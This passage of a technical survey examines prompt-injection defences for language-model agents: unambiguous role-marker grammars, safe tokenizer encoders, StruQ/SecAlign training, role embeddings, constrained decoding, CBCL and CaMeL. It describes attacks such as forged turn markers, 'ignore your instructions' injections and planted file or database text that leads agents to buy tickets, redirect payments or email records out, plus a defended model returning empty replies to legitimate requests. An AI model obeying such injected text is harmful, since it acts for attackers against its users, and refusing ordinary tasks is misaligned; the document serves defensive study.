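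The objection is stronger when the model identifies the speaker correctly and obeys anyway. Probes for role confusion can't detect this, and under Sassaman and colleagues' definition it would count as a problem of meaning, not parsing. The objection is also right that no remedy for models yet matches parameterised queries. No written grammar defines how a model reads its input, so an operator can test whether the model's reading agrees with the server's but can't prove that it always will.

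For this reason, David C recommends limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model. For example, he cites the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the rail assistant could not buy tickets while working with the station's page, even if it misidentified the page's author.

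## Structured queries and models trained to follow them

Parameterised queries protect a database by sending it the command and the values separately. An operator can do something similar with the role markers that ordinary software adds to a prompt to divide the conversation into turns. With the right encoder, the operator can prove that these markers have only one possible reading. The encoder cannot make the model follow these divisions, so researchers have also changed how models are trained to treat the text between the markers.

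### A grammar for the conversation frame

A vocabulary consists of ordinary ids and reserved ids. Let s be the reserved id that starts a turn and e the reserved id that ends one, and give each role an id of its own. (Many real formats write the role as a word, which complicates the notation but not the argument.) The grammar of the frame is then

Conversation → Turn Conversation | ε

Turn → s Role Text e

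Role → system | user | assistant | tool

Text → x Text | ε, where x is any ordinary id

A customer's question and the assistant's reply become s, user, the ids of the question, e, s, assistant, the ids of the reply, e. A machine with three states can recognise every such sequence, so the language is regular:

| State | Id it reads | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Between turns | s | Expecting a role |
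| Expecting a role | Any role id | Inside text |
| Inside text | Any ordinary id | Inside text |
| Inside text | e | Between turns |

The machine starts between turns and must finish there, unless the prompt opens an assistant turn for the model to fill, in which case it finishes just after the role id. In each state, an id allows at most one move, so a valid sequence has only one path through the machine.

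It also has only one reading as a list of messages. The id e occurs nowhere except at the end of a turn, so cutting the sequence after every e separates the turns. Within a turn, the id after s is the role, and everything from there to e is text. If F turns a list of messages M into ids and G does this cutting, then

G(F(M)) = M

for every list M. This is the condition that the browser's reading of the null-byte certificate violated.

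Now suppose that text may contain any id, including reserved ones. Let a and b be two runs of ordinary ids, and consider the sequence

s tool a e s system b e

The grammar allows two readings of it:

| Reading | Messages |
|---|---|
| Two turns | A tool message containing a, then a system message containing b |
| One turn | A tool message containing a, e, s, system, b |

In the rail example, a could be the notice about engineering works and b could be an instruction from the page's author. The application's list contains one tool message, but F produces the same ids for a list with a tool message and a system message, so no G can recover both lists from that sequence. Each boundary doubles the number of possible readings, because it may be genuine or part of the text. A sequence that looks like n turns therefore has 2^(n − 1) readings, or 512 for ten turns.

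The language is still regular after this change, so a weak language class does not by itself prevent a parser differential. A program could get a single reading by ending each turn at the first e. But C programs ended certificate names at the first null byte in the same way, and got a different name from the one the certificate authority had read.

### Length fields and prepared statements

Text can contain any token id if its length is stored before it. If the tool message began with the number 40, the next 40 ids would be text, whatever they were. Certificates store strings this way, and the null byte did no harm in programs that used the stored length. But the Android flaws show that two programs can read a length differently. A language model would also have to count ids to find the end of the text, and nobody can write that rule into it. An end marker that text cannot contain is easier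 for a model to use because the model only has to detect it.

A prepared statement, or parameterised query, needs no end marker because the application supplies the values separately from the command, which contains placeholders for them.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt injection as the latest of many flaws caused by sending commands and data over the same channel. Early payphones played a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, so callers could get free calls by playing that tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by separating the signals from the speech. *StruQ* proposes a similar change for language models, called a structured query. The application supplies the prompt and the data as separate inputs, and the model follows only instructions in the prompt.

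The comparison with a database applies only to the model's input, because only training leads the model to treat the two parts of that input differently.

### Adding role markers by id

To produce the unambiguous frame, an encoder can build the prompt from ids instead of from one string:

1. Append the ids that start the turn and name its role.
2. Encode the message's text separately, with a tokenizer that cannot produce reserved ids.
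3. Append the id that ends the turn.
4. Repeat for each message and join the lists of ids, without converting them back into text.

Mistral's older format wrote the instruction markers as plain text, so a user who typed those markers could break the template. Its newer control tokens exist only as ids, and their printed names are only for people to read. Mistral's reference library therefore takes a structured chat request as input, and the tokenizer has a separate method for encoding the content of a user message.

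Some code for Meta's Llama 3 models follows the same pattern. *llama-3.2-from-scratch / tokenizer.py*, an independent reimplementation, looks up the header marker's id in a table and appends it directly. By default, it allows no special tokens when encoding text. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, likewise has a separate function for encoding Llama 3's special tokens. Hugging Face's default tokenizer for Llama 3 instead converts marker text into a reserved id. Two servers running the same Llama weights could therefore process a customer's message differently, with one treating marker text as a turn boundary and the other treating it as ordinary text.

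OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, lets developers choose what happens when a message contains the text of a reserved token. According to comments in a tokenizer file from Microsoft's BitNet project, which Morph mirrors, the library can produce the reserved id, encode the characters as natural text or raise an error. Raising an error is closest to LangSec's advice to reject invalid input, but it would also reject a message from a customer who pasted in programming documentation that mentions a reserved token. Encoding the characters as text keeps the message intact and prevents them from acting as a reserved token.

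Encoding pieces separately can change the ids, as the Axolotl example showed. For SentencePiece, a common tokenizer library, PyTorch's code avoids this by putting a known token before the later string and removing that token's id afterwards. Developers can also make the reverse of the usual mistake by encoding genuine role markers as normal text. According to PyTorch's notes, the Llama 4 tokenizer treats text from a custom prompt template as normal text, so any role markers an operator added there would reach the model split into ordinary tokens.

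### An encoder for untrusted text

Zhan and colleagues built an encoder of this kind for existing open models. It copies the model's tokenizer and removes the step that searches for reserved strings from the copy, but keeps the merge rules and the step that prepares the text. The copy encodes untrusted text, and the normal tokenizer encodes the rest of the prompt.

Two simpler approaches fail without raising an error. One is to turn on the split_special_tokens option, which leaves many tool-protocol tokens whole. The other is to call the merge algorithm directly, which avoids the search for reserved strings but also skips the step that prepares the text. As a result, it drops leading spaces and some accents, and returns nothing for emoji. A developer would probably test it on role markers, which are plain ASCII, and see no errors.

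Removing the search is enough when every reserved id lies outside the base vocabulary, because merges can produce only ids inside it. Kimi K2 is an exception because its base vocabulary contains five tool-protocol ids. For such tokenizers, Zhan and colleagues take the possible ways to split the text into tokens, exclude any that use a reserved id and choose the shortest that remains. At least one always remains, because the vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes.

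Let U be the encoder for untrusted text and D the decoder. For every untrusted text u, U should satisfy two conditions:

- U(u) contains only ordinary ids.
- D(U(u)) = u.

The condition on ids ensures that the frame can be read in only one way, and the round-trip condition ensures that the model receives every character of the message. The encoder met both conditions on every configuration that Zhan and colleagues served. It requires no training and adds very little overhead. Tokens cannot merge across the edge of the untrusted text, but in 120 test prompts for each of two models, this added at most one token when the text contained no markers.

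The guarantee holds only if the operator labels all untrusted text correctly, including text in less obvious fields such as a tool's description. Later programs also must not decode the prompt and encode it again, since that would merge the split markers back into reserved ids.

Even when the server does all this, it guarantees only that the message boundaries stay intact. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B still obeyed many injected instructions, even though every forged marker had been split and the tool message reached the model intact. To prevent that, developers have to change the model.

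### StruQ's front end and training

StruQ combines a protected frame with a model trained to use it. Sizhe Chen led this work and its two successors, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. StruQ adapts the prompt format of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. In Alpaca's format, plain-text headings introduce the instruction, the input and the response. StruQ replaces the parts of these headings with five reserved tokens.

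A front end then assembles the prompt. It deletes the text of the reserved tokens from the data, along with any pair of hash marks, because the original headings began with them. Deleting one string can create another. For example, deleting CUT from CCUTUT leaves CUT. The front end therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. Every pass that changes the text also shortens it, so the process eventually ends, and the final text contains none of the forbidden strings.

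The filter protects the frame but damages some messages. If a document marked its headings with two hash marks, the filter would remove them. In terms of the LangSec equation, the model would receive a different message from the one the application sent. Zhan and colleagues' encoder avoids this by changing only the token ids.

To train the model, Chen and colleagues modified a public set of about 52,000 instructions with sample answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. They added an unrelated instruction to the end of the data in a quarter of the examples, and in the remaining quarter they added a fake reply and a fake heading, followed by an unrelated instruction. Examples that had no data stayed unchanged. The correct answer always responded only to the original prompt. The added instructions came from the same set as the genuine ones, so wording did not distinguish them and the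 model had to learn from their position.

The team initialized each new token's input vector with the vector of the word or symbol that the token replaced, because the fine-tuning was too short to learn useful vectors from scratch.

They tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks whose data told the model to print a certain word. The table shows attack success rates in percent, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of answers to ordinary requests that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

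| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore its instructions | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Forges a reply and a new instruction with the real headings | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Does the same with slightly altered headings | 96 | 1 | 96 | 1 |
| Uses wording that another model refined for each task | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Adds text computed from the model's own gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |
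| *Usefulness on ordinary requests* | 67.2 | 67.6 | 80.0 | 78.7 |

StruQ stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks, with almost no loss of usefulness. Prompting alone was far less effective. When Llama received a warning not to follow instructions in the data, forged headings still succeeded in 83% of cases. Repeating the original task after the data lowered this to 39%.

The two computed attacks show the limit of explaining attacks as parser differentials. The filter kept the reserved tokens out of the data, but the model still followed instructions that were plainly inside the data section, so these attacks did not need to forge a boundary. The gradient attack is a test of the worst case, because it requires access to the model's weights and more than 100 times the computing time of a handwritten attack. The other computed attack needs only about 100 queries to the model.

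The contribution of the reserved tokens is less clear. In a comparison on Llama, a version with Alpaca's plain-text headings, the same training and the filter on hash marks also kept the success rate of attacks with forged or altered headings to 1%. The filter and training therefore account for most of the measured protection, though with plain-text headings the guarantee holds only if the filter catches every form of text that the model might accept as a heading. The plain-text version scored 66.0% for usefulness, against 67.6% with reserved tokens throughout, and formats that mixed plain text and reserved tokens scored between 60.2% and 64.0%.

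StruQ suits programs that call a model with a fixed prompt and varying data. Chen and colleagues did not design it for open-ended chat, since people are unlikely to mark which parts of their own messages are instructions.

### Training against the wrong answer

StruQ's training rewards the right answer but never shows the model what a wrong one looks like. If x is a prompt that contains an injection and y⁺ is the answer to the genuine instruction, its loss is

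L = −log p(y⁺ | x)

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, point out that training a model to give the desired answer, y⁺, can make that answer more likely without making the attacker's answer much less likely, because the model can write a vast number of different replies. SecAlign adds the attacker's answer, y⁻, to the training data. Nobody has to write y⁻, because each injected instruction comes from another example in the dataset that already has an answer.

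The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one reply to another. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the model as it was at the start. The loss is

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training makes the right answer twice as likely and the attacker's answer half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.626. Comparing each probability with its starting value discourages the model from drifting too far.

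On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the attacker's answer to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting the right answer. The difference also shows in the strongest attack on two models that already followed instructions:

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

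SecAlign did not reduce either model's usefulness score, whereas StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points. These tests again used short, single-turn tasks, with a fixed word as the requested response.

Wallace and others at OpenAI introduced a related approach, the instruction hierarchy, a few months after StruQ. StruQ has two levels, prompt and data. The hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked message when they conflict. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. When Chen and colleagues put injections in a tool result for that model, attacks telling it to ignore its instructions succeeded 1% of the time. They could not run attacks that require access to the model's weights. The hierarchy was an early form of the ranking now in OpenAI's *Model Spec*.

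### The cost for agents

SecAlign's good usefulness scores did not carry over to larger models and longer tasks. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed without any attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In an agent's prompt, the system message often contains several instructions and the user's request comes last. In one test, the model returned an empty reply when the user asked it to read a file and adjust a rent payment. The rail company's assistant could fail in the same way by treating a customer's question as an attack.

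Meta-SecAlign changes the training in two ways. It puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, and it uses the model's own earlier answers as examples instead of an old OpenAI model's. The model does not need to be secure already to produce these examples, because it generates the right answer from a clean prompt and the wrong answer from the injected instruction alone.

The model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks with both the new positions and the new answers, but 15.5% with either change alone. With answers from GPT-5, which were of high quality but in a different style, it completed 57.7%.

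The table compares the three versions of Llama-3.3-70B. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| Web-navigation tasks completed | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient attack success | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

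SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because a model that rarely completes a task is also unlikely to complete an attacker's. Meta-SecAlign's increase in completed tasks is unusual. The undefended model often made no usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop, and the new training happened to fix both faults. On Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

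The researchers tested whether training a model to ignore instructions in data also makes it worse at reading them. They asked models to paraphrase sentences that were themselves commands. Meta-SecAlign paraphrased 78.9% correctly, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model, which often followed the commands instead. This would help the rail assistant handle a page that tells passengers to change at Leeds.

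Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted data a separate role and assumes that text in that role cannot escape it. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's harmony library as an example of software that ensures this. The audit in *Nameless Tokenization* found that most open models' tokenizers do not ensure it by default. An operator would need an encoder like the one Zhan and colleagues describe before relying on Meta-SecAlign's results.

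### Role labels in the input vectors

In a normal chat format, only a few tokens in each message indicate its role, and the model has to carry that information across the whole text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead attach a role to every token. Each token has a label h, which is 0 for system text, 1 for user text, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. The model learns one vector for each label and adds it to the token's usual vector:

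v = E_token[id] + E_role[h]

The software takes the labels from its own list of messages and sends them alongside the ids. Even if a forged marker on the station's page reached the model as a reserved id, its label would still be 2. The labels therefore identify the speaker without the markers, although two neighbouring messages with the same role would still need a marker between them.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data. With reserved delimiters alone, the model resisted an average of 50.6% of injections placed at the end of the data, across four kinds of attack. Adding role vectors raised this to 66.4%, while the usefulness score barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.1%. When the training data included attacks, role vectors raised resistance to unfamiliar ones from 82.9% to 90.3%.

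A later test, reported in *ASIDE*, did not reproduce the gain. In the same kind of experiment on the same model, average resistance was 54.7% without role vectors and 55.8% with them. Across six models, role vectors did not consistently improve Zverev and colleagues' separation score. The ordinary models in this test already had reserved delimiters and a prompt explicitly identifying the data, so role vectors may have had less to add. The difference between roles was easy to detect in the model's early layers but faded in later ones.

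ASIDE marks data by rotating its input vectors through 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in a vector in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is at right angles to it because the products −x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ cancel in every pair. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters at the input. The model learns to use the rotated vectors through ordinary instruction tuning, again without examples of attacks.

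The table gives the separation scores, followed by the share of instructions in the same test that each model carried out. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, role vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Carried out, ordinary | Carried out, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
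| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

ASIDE improved separation on these four models without reducing the share of instructions they carried out. In two other models that share fell, from 70.3% to 63.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% for Mistral 7B, which also gained the most in separation, 44.1 points. The researchers attribute Mistral's drop to an unreliable measure, because the model's score on a general test rose slightly. Still, a model that carries out fewer instructions is a weaker example of successful separation.

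ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of injections across the six models, from 14.7% to 4.9% for those hidden in ordinary text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for those hidden in code. To check that the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers gave the injected words unrotated vectors and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often.

These tests covered single exchanges with two roles, instructions and data. An agent's conversation has many turns, and the same passage can change from data to instructions, as when a customer asks the rail assistant to follow the steps on a page. A design with fixed labels would need a way for software to record that permission.

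### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can try others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-SecAlign, like existing defences, remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, including those in a 2026 study by Nasr and others that searched for injections to defeat particular defences. Wu and colleagues also report only limited protection against attackers who adapt.

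It is also unclear how these models would respond to a forged marker that kept its reserved id. Zhan and colleagues suggest repeating their comparison on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, changing only the ids and keeping the text fixed. This would show whether the training weakens the authority of reserved tokens or only teaches the model to resist familiar wording. For StruQ, Chen and colleagues expect that forged headings with the real delimiters would work without the filter. The training teaches the model to rely on those delimiters, so the front end must filter them out of the data.

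## Restricted languages for agents and their tools

An encoder that protects the role markers fixes where each message begins and ends, but it doesn't restrict the text inside. Some designs also require that text to belong to a formal language, so that a program can reject a malformed message before anything acts on it, as LangSec researchers recommend. The restriction can apply to a model's tool calls or to messages between agents.

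### Tool calls as a LangSec problem

Von Hippel and Miyazono write in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (2025) that two common features of AI systems, structured output and tool use, need this approach. With structured output, a developer asks the model for data in a fixed format, usually JSON, so that other software can read it.

Developers tend to add features to their structured-output parsers as customers request them, and to run these parsers inside the main application without isolation. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write output that exploits a bug in such a parser. Tools often run on the same server as the application, and some database tools execute any command the model writes. Restricting those commands to a small, safe sublanguage would block many dangerous ones.

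Von Hippel and Miyazono obtained figures from Maitai, a company that hosts and routes models, to show how common these features are. About 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. Together they make up roughly half of the traffic, but the figures come from a single provider, and the number of requests behind the percentages is unknown.

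Their survey of start-up founders is much weaker evidence. Four of the five respondents used structured output or specialised languages. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The sample wasn't random, since all five companies had the same investor, which also backs von Hippel's company. The two researchers call the results anecdotal.

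Their argument is more convincing for structured output than for tools. Their examples of tool misuse include SQL injection, which a restricted command language can prevent, and phishing, which it may not prevent because a phishing email can be a valid email.

### Constraining a model's output to a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents a model from writing a malformed call in the first place. The rail company could give its assistant this grammar:

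Call → find ( Station ) | buy ( Station , Count )

Station → York | Leeds

Count → 1 | 2

The server then runs a loop, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes in general form:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. A grammar engine checks whether the output so far, followed by each token, could still grow into a valid call.
3. The engine sets the probability of every token that fails the check to zero.
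4. The server picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and starts again.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of `find`, `buy`, `buy(`, `(`, `Yo`, `rk`, `York`, `Leeds`, `,`, `,2`, `1`, `2`, `2)`, `)`, `Sorry` and a token that ends the output. The table traces one call.

| Output so far | Tokens still available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `find`, `buy`, `buy(` |
| `buy(` | `Yo`, `York`, `Leeds` |
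| `buy(Yo` | `rk` |
| `buy(York` | `,` and `,2` |
| `buy(York,2` | `)` |
| `buy(York,2)` | End of output |

The boundaries of the grammar's symbols and the model's tokens do not match. York is one symbol in the grammar, but the model can write it as two tokens, and the token `buy(` covers two symbols. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, call this token misalignment and give a harder case, in which the symbol B is an a followed by one or more b's, C is an a followed by one or more c's, and the grammar requires B and C to alternate, starting with B. The token `aba` contains a complete B and the first letter of another B or C. The engine has to allow this token, because a c may come next, and then block b at the following step.

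Conventional parsers work in two stages. A lexer groups characters into symbols, and the parser checks their order. Park and colleagues precompute a table that connects these stages to the model's vocabulary. For every lexer state and token, the table lists the symbol sequences that could result. During generation, the engine keeps the tokens whose sequences the parser can accept. Masking the others took 5 to 32 milliseconds per generated token, and preparing a grammar was nearly 18 times faster than with earlier methods.

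They also found that existing engines sometimes blocked tokens that the grammar allowed. This is another parser differential, between the written grammar and the program that enforces it.

In the toy example, the model can never write `Sorry`, so it has to call a tool whether or not it needs one. Tang and Zheng's small models kept calling tools for the same reason. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that opens a tool call, then enforces that tool's grammar until the call is complete. vLLM and SGLang have adopted the engine, and in tests it slowed generation by no more than 6%. However, a misspelled tag would not switch the grammar on, so the output parser still has to handle malformed calls.

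Applying a grammar to the wrong part of the output can disable tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) traces a fault in a working agent to a JSON format that its developers had set for the final answer. The server enforced the format from the first token, so the model could not write the tag for a tool call and produced valid JSON without looking anything up. The paper's remedy is to enforce the format only after the model has finished using its tools.

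Earlier work cited in *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) found that masking distorts a model's probabilities, so it can also change which valid call the model makes. Suppose the rail assistant starts its reply with "buy" 60% of the time and "find" 40% of the time. After "buy", it usually continues "…ing this ticket needs your confirmation" and completes a purchase only 10% of the time. After "find", it completes a search 90% of the time. Without the mask, purchases make up 6% of all replies and searches 36%, so one valid call in seven (14%) is a purchase. Under the grammar, every reply that starts with "buy" has to become a purchase, including those that would have asked for confirmation, so purchases rise to 60% of valid calls.

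### CBCL, a formal language for agents

The Common Business Communication Language (CBCL) applies LangSec to messages between agents. O'Connor (2026), in *CBCL*, designed it so that every message belongs to a deterministic context-free language, the class for which equivalence is decidable. Messages are nested lists in round brackets, and the first item in each list gives its type. There are eight core types, including tell, ask and reply:

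`(ask @alice "Status of task-42?" :thread conv-17)`

Agents can add vocabulary by sending each other definitions called dialects. A dialect contains templates that turn new message types into core ones. In a logistics dialect, an agent might send this message:

`(lang logistics (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))`

The receiver's software would expand it into an ordinary "tell" message to a tracking service. That message contains a shipment request with the same package number and route, and the template sets the priority to "normal" because the sender gave none.

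Each dialect definition is itself a CBCL message, so agents do not need a second parser to read it. Three invariants limit what a dialect can do. O'Connor proved properties of these invariants in Lean 4, a programming language and proof checker, and wrote a faster implementation in Rust.

| Invariant | What Lean 4 checks | What only the Rust code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no template may refer to itself, directly or through other templates | The test finds every such loop and raises no false alarms | The same test in deployed software |
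| R2: at most 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of checking | Declared limits are within these bounds, and expansion always stops after a set number of steps | The limit on actual elapsed time |
| R3: no dialect may redefine a core message type | A dialect that passes the test redefines none of them | The same test in deployed software |

R1 rejects a template called "bomb" that expands into two more bombs, and R3 rejects a dialect that gives "tell" a new meaning.

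Adding dialects to CBCL could still have made it nondeterministic, because the union of two deterministic languages is not always deterministic. For example, one language might consist of some a's followed by equally many b's, and another of some a's followed by twice as many b's. A machine with one stack can recognise either language without guessing. If the input may belong to either, however, the machine has to guess at the first b whether to match one b or two with each a. CBCL removes the guess by labelling the front of the input with the word "lang" and the dialect's name. O'Connor proved in Lean that installing a dialect keeps the language deterministic, provided that each dialect on an agent has a unique name.

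The Lean development contains 176 theorems. They establish that its parser always stops and accepts exactly the messages in the written grammar. For converting data to text and back, the proofs cover symbols in general and ten specific cases, but not every possible message. The proofs also apply only to the Lean parser. O'Connor compared the Rust parser with it only by differential testing. Signature checks and the spread of dialects between agents also depend on the Rust code. (The abstract on the LangSec workshop's page still describes an older implementation in another language.)

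CBCL's parser never confuses a dialect definition with message content, and O'Connor argues that CBCL therefore addresses a cause of prompt injection. But the text inside quotation marks can be any sentence. If the receiving agent passes the question about task 42 to a language model, the model could still follow an instruction hidden in it. O'Connor tested recursive dialects, oversized messages and attempts to redefine core types, but did not measure prompt injection.

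Agents can also parse a message identically but still disagree about what it means, for example about how soon a "normal" shipment should leave. Dialect authors can attach sample inputs with their expected expansions, and a receiving agent can check that its software produces the same results. This catches faulty templates but not deeper disagreements about meaning.

Because of the limits on templates, a dialect can't add up the items on an invoice, confirm that a checksum matches the other fields or make sure that a reply refers to an earlier message. Ordinary application code, which O'Connor's proofs don't cover, has to do these checks.

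### A valid call that does harm

Suppose a bank's customer asks an assistant to pay the bill in a certain file. The genuine bill is for £98.70, payable to account A. An attacker has replaced the file with one that names account B. The two versions lead to these calls:

`send_money(recipient="A", amount=98.70)`

`send_money(recipient="B", amount=98.70)`

Both calls belong to the tool's language, and their parse trees have the same shape. Checking the account number's length and check digits doesn't distinguish them either if both accounts exist. A stricter grammar could allow only account A, but someone would have to supply that account before the assistant read the file. The calls differ in where the account number came from and whether they match what the customer meant to authorise, neither of which is part of their syntax.

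The same applies to the rail assistant. `buy(York,2)` is a valid call whether the customer asked for two tickets or the station's page did.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses two models and an interpreter. The privileged model takes the user's request and writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call, but it isn't given what the tools return. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text and can't call tools. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check a security policy before every call.

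For the question about the 9:40 to York, the program would fetch the station's page, have the quarantined model extract whether the train runs, and show the answer to the customer. The program contains no purchase call, so text on the page cannot cause a purchase. In LangSec terms, the program defines a small language of permitted call sequences for a single task, and CaMeL fixes that language before any untrusted text arrives.

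Untrusted text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the customer asked the assistant to buy a ticket whenever the train was running, a false statement on the page could trigger the purchase.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with its policies on and off on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attack column counts only runs that finished.

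| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan alone stopped nearly all the attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file access that the plan would never include. The policies blocked the remaining attacks but also many legitimate tasks. Because there were only 16 banking tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

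Two of the five successful attacks show how a plan can become too permissive. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and had a branch for every tool. This program was effectively an interpreter for commands from an untrusted file, so the attacker could use any of those tools.

### Agents that pass instructions to other agents

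CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, a second summarised them and a third sent the message. The database contained a planted instruction to email the records to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as data. But the second agent put its summary into a written request to the third, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and sent the email.

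A parser differential arises between agents when one treats a passage as data and the next treats it as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this in much the same way as parameterised queries fix SQL injection. Each request has one field for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate fields. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so these results are little evidence of how much CaMeL protects the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model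 in a large public competition.

The drawbacks are clearer. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the fields lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. For example, if the station's page referred passengers to a bus timetable, the agent could not fetch the timetable unless its plan already allowed for that.

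### A proof about what untrusted text can change

CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. For example, when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer string, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted. Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, first released in February 2026. It has a security theorem that they checked in Lean.

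Every value in the language has a label, which can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A result takes on the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions that determined which code ran. A tool such as `buy` can then reject arguments labeled untrusted.

The theorem concerns noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted inputs doesn't change the trusted results. Two complications make it harder to state for agents. Models choose words partly at random, so one input leads to a range of outcomes. Some runs also never finish, including those that a policy stops. Let μ and ν give the probabilities of each trusted outcome with two different versions of a web page. Their totals can be below 1 because of unfinished runs. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists for which

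μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

Suppose the original page leads to "no purchase" in 70% of runs and an altered page does so in 90%, while the other runs never finish. Setting ω to 0.9 for "no purchase" satisfies the condition, so the theorem allows this difference. Now suppose the original page leads to "no purchase" in 90% of runs, and the altered page leads to "no purchase" in 80% and "purchase" in 20%. ω would have to be at least 0.9 for "no purchase" and 0.2 for "purchase". These add up to 1.1, which exceeds 1, so the theorem rules this difference out. If every run finishes, the two pages must lead to each outcome with the same probability.

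The proof assumes nothing about how well the model behaves, and covers programs that the model writes during the run. But it depends on several other conditions:

- Developers label every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.
- The tools and their data are part of the program. Real websites and bank servers would be outside it.
- An attacker may affect whether a run finishes.
- The program doesn't relabel untrusted data as trusted.

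Useful agents often need to break the last condition, so the language includes an explicit relabelling command called endorsement. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't expose secrets, but it removes the protection against untrusted data for whatever it relabels.

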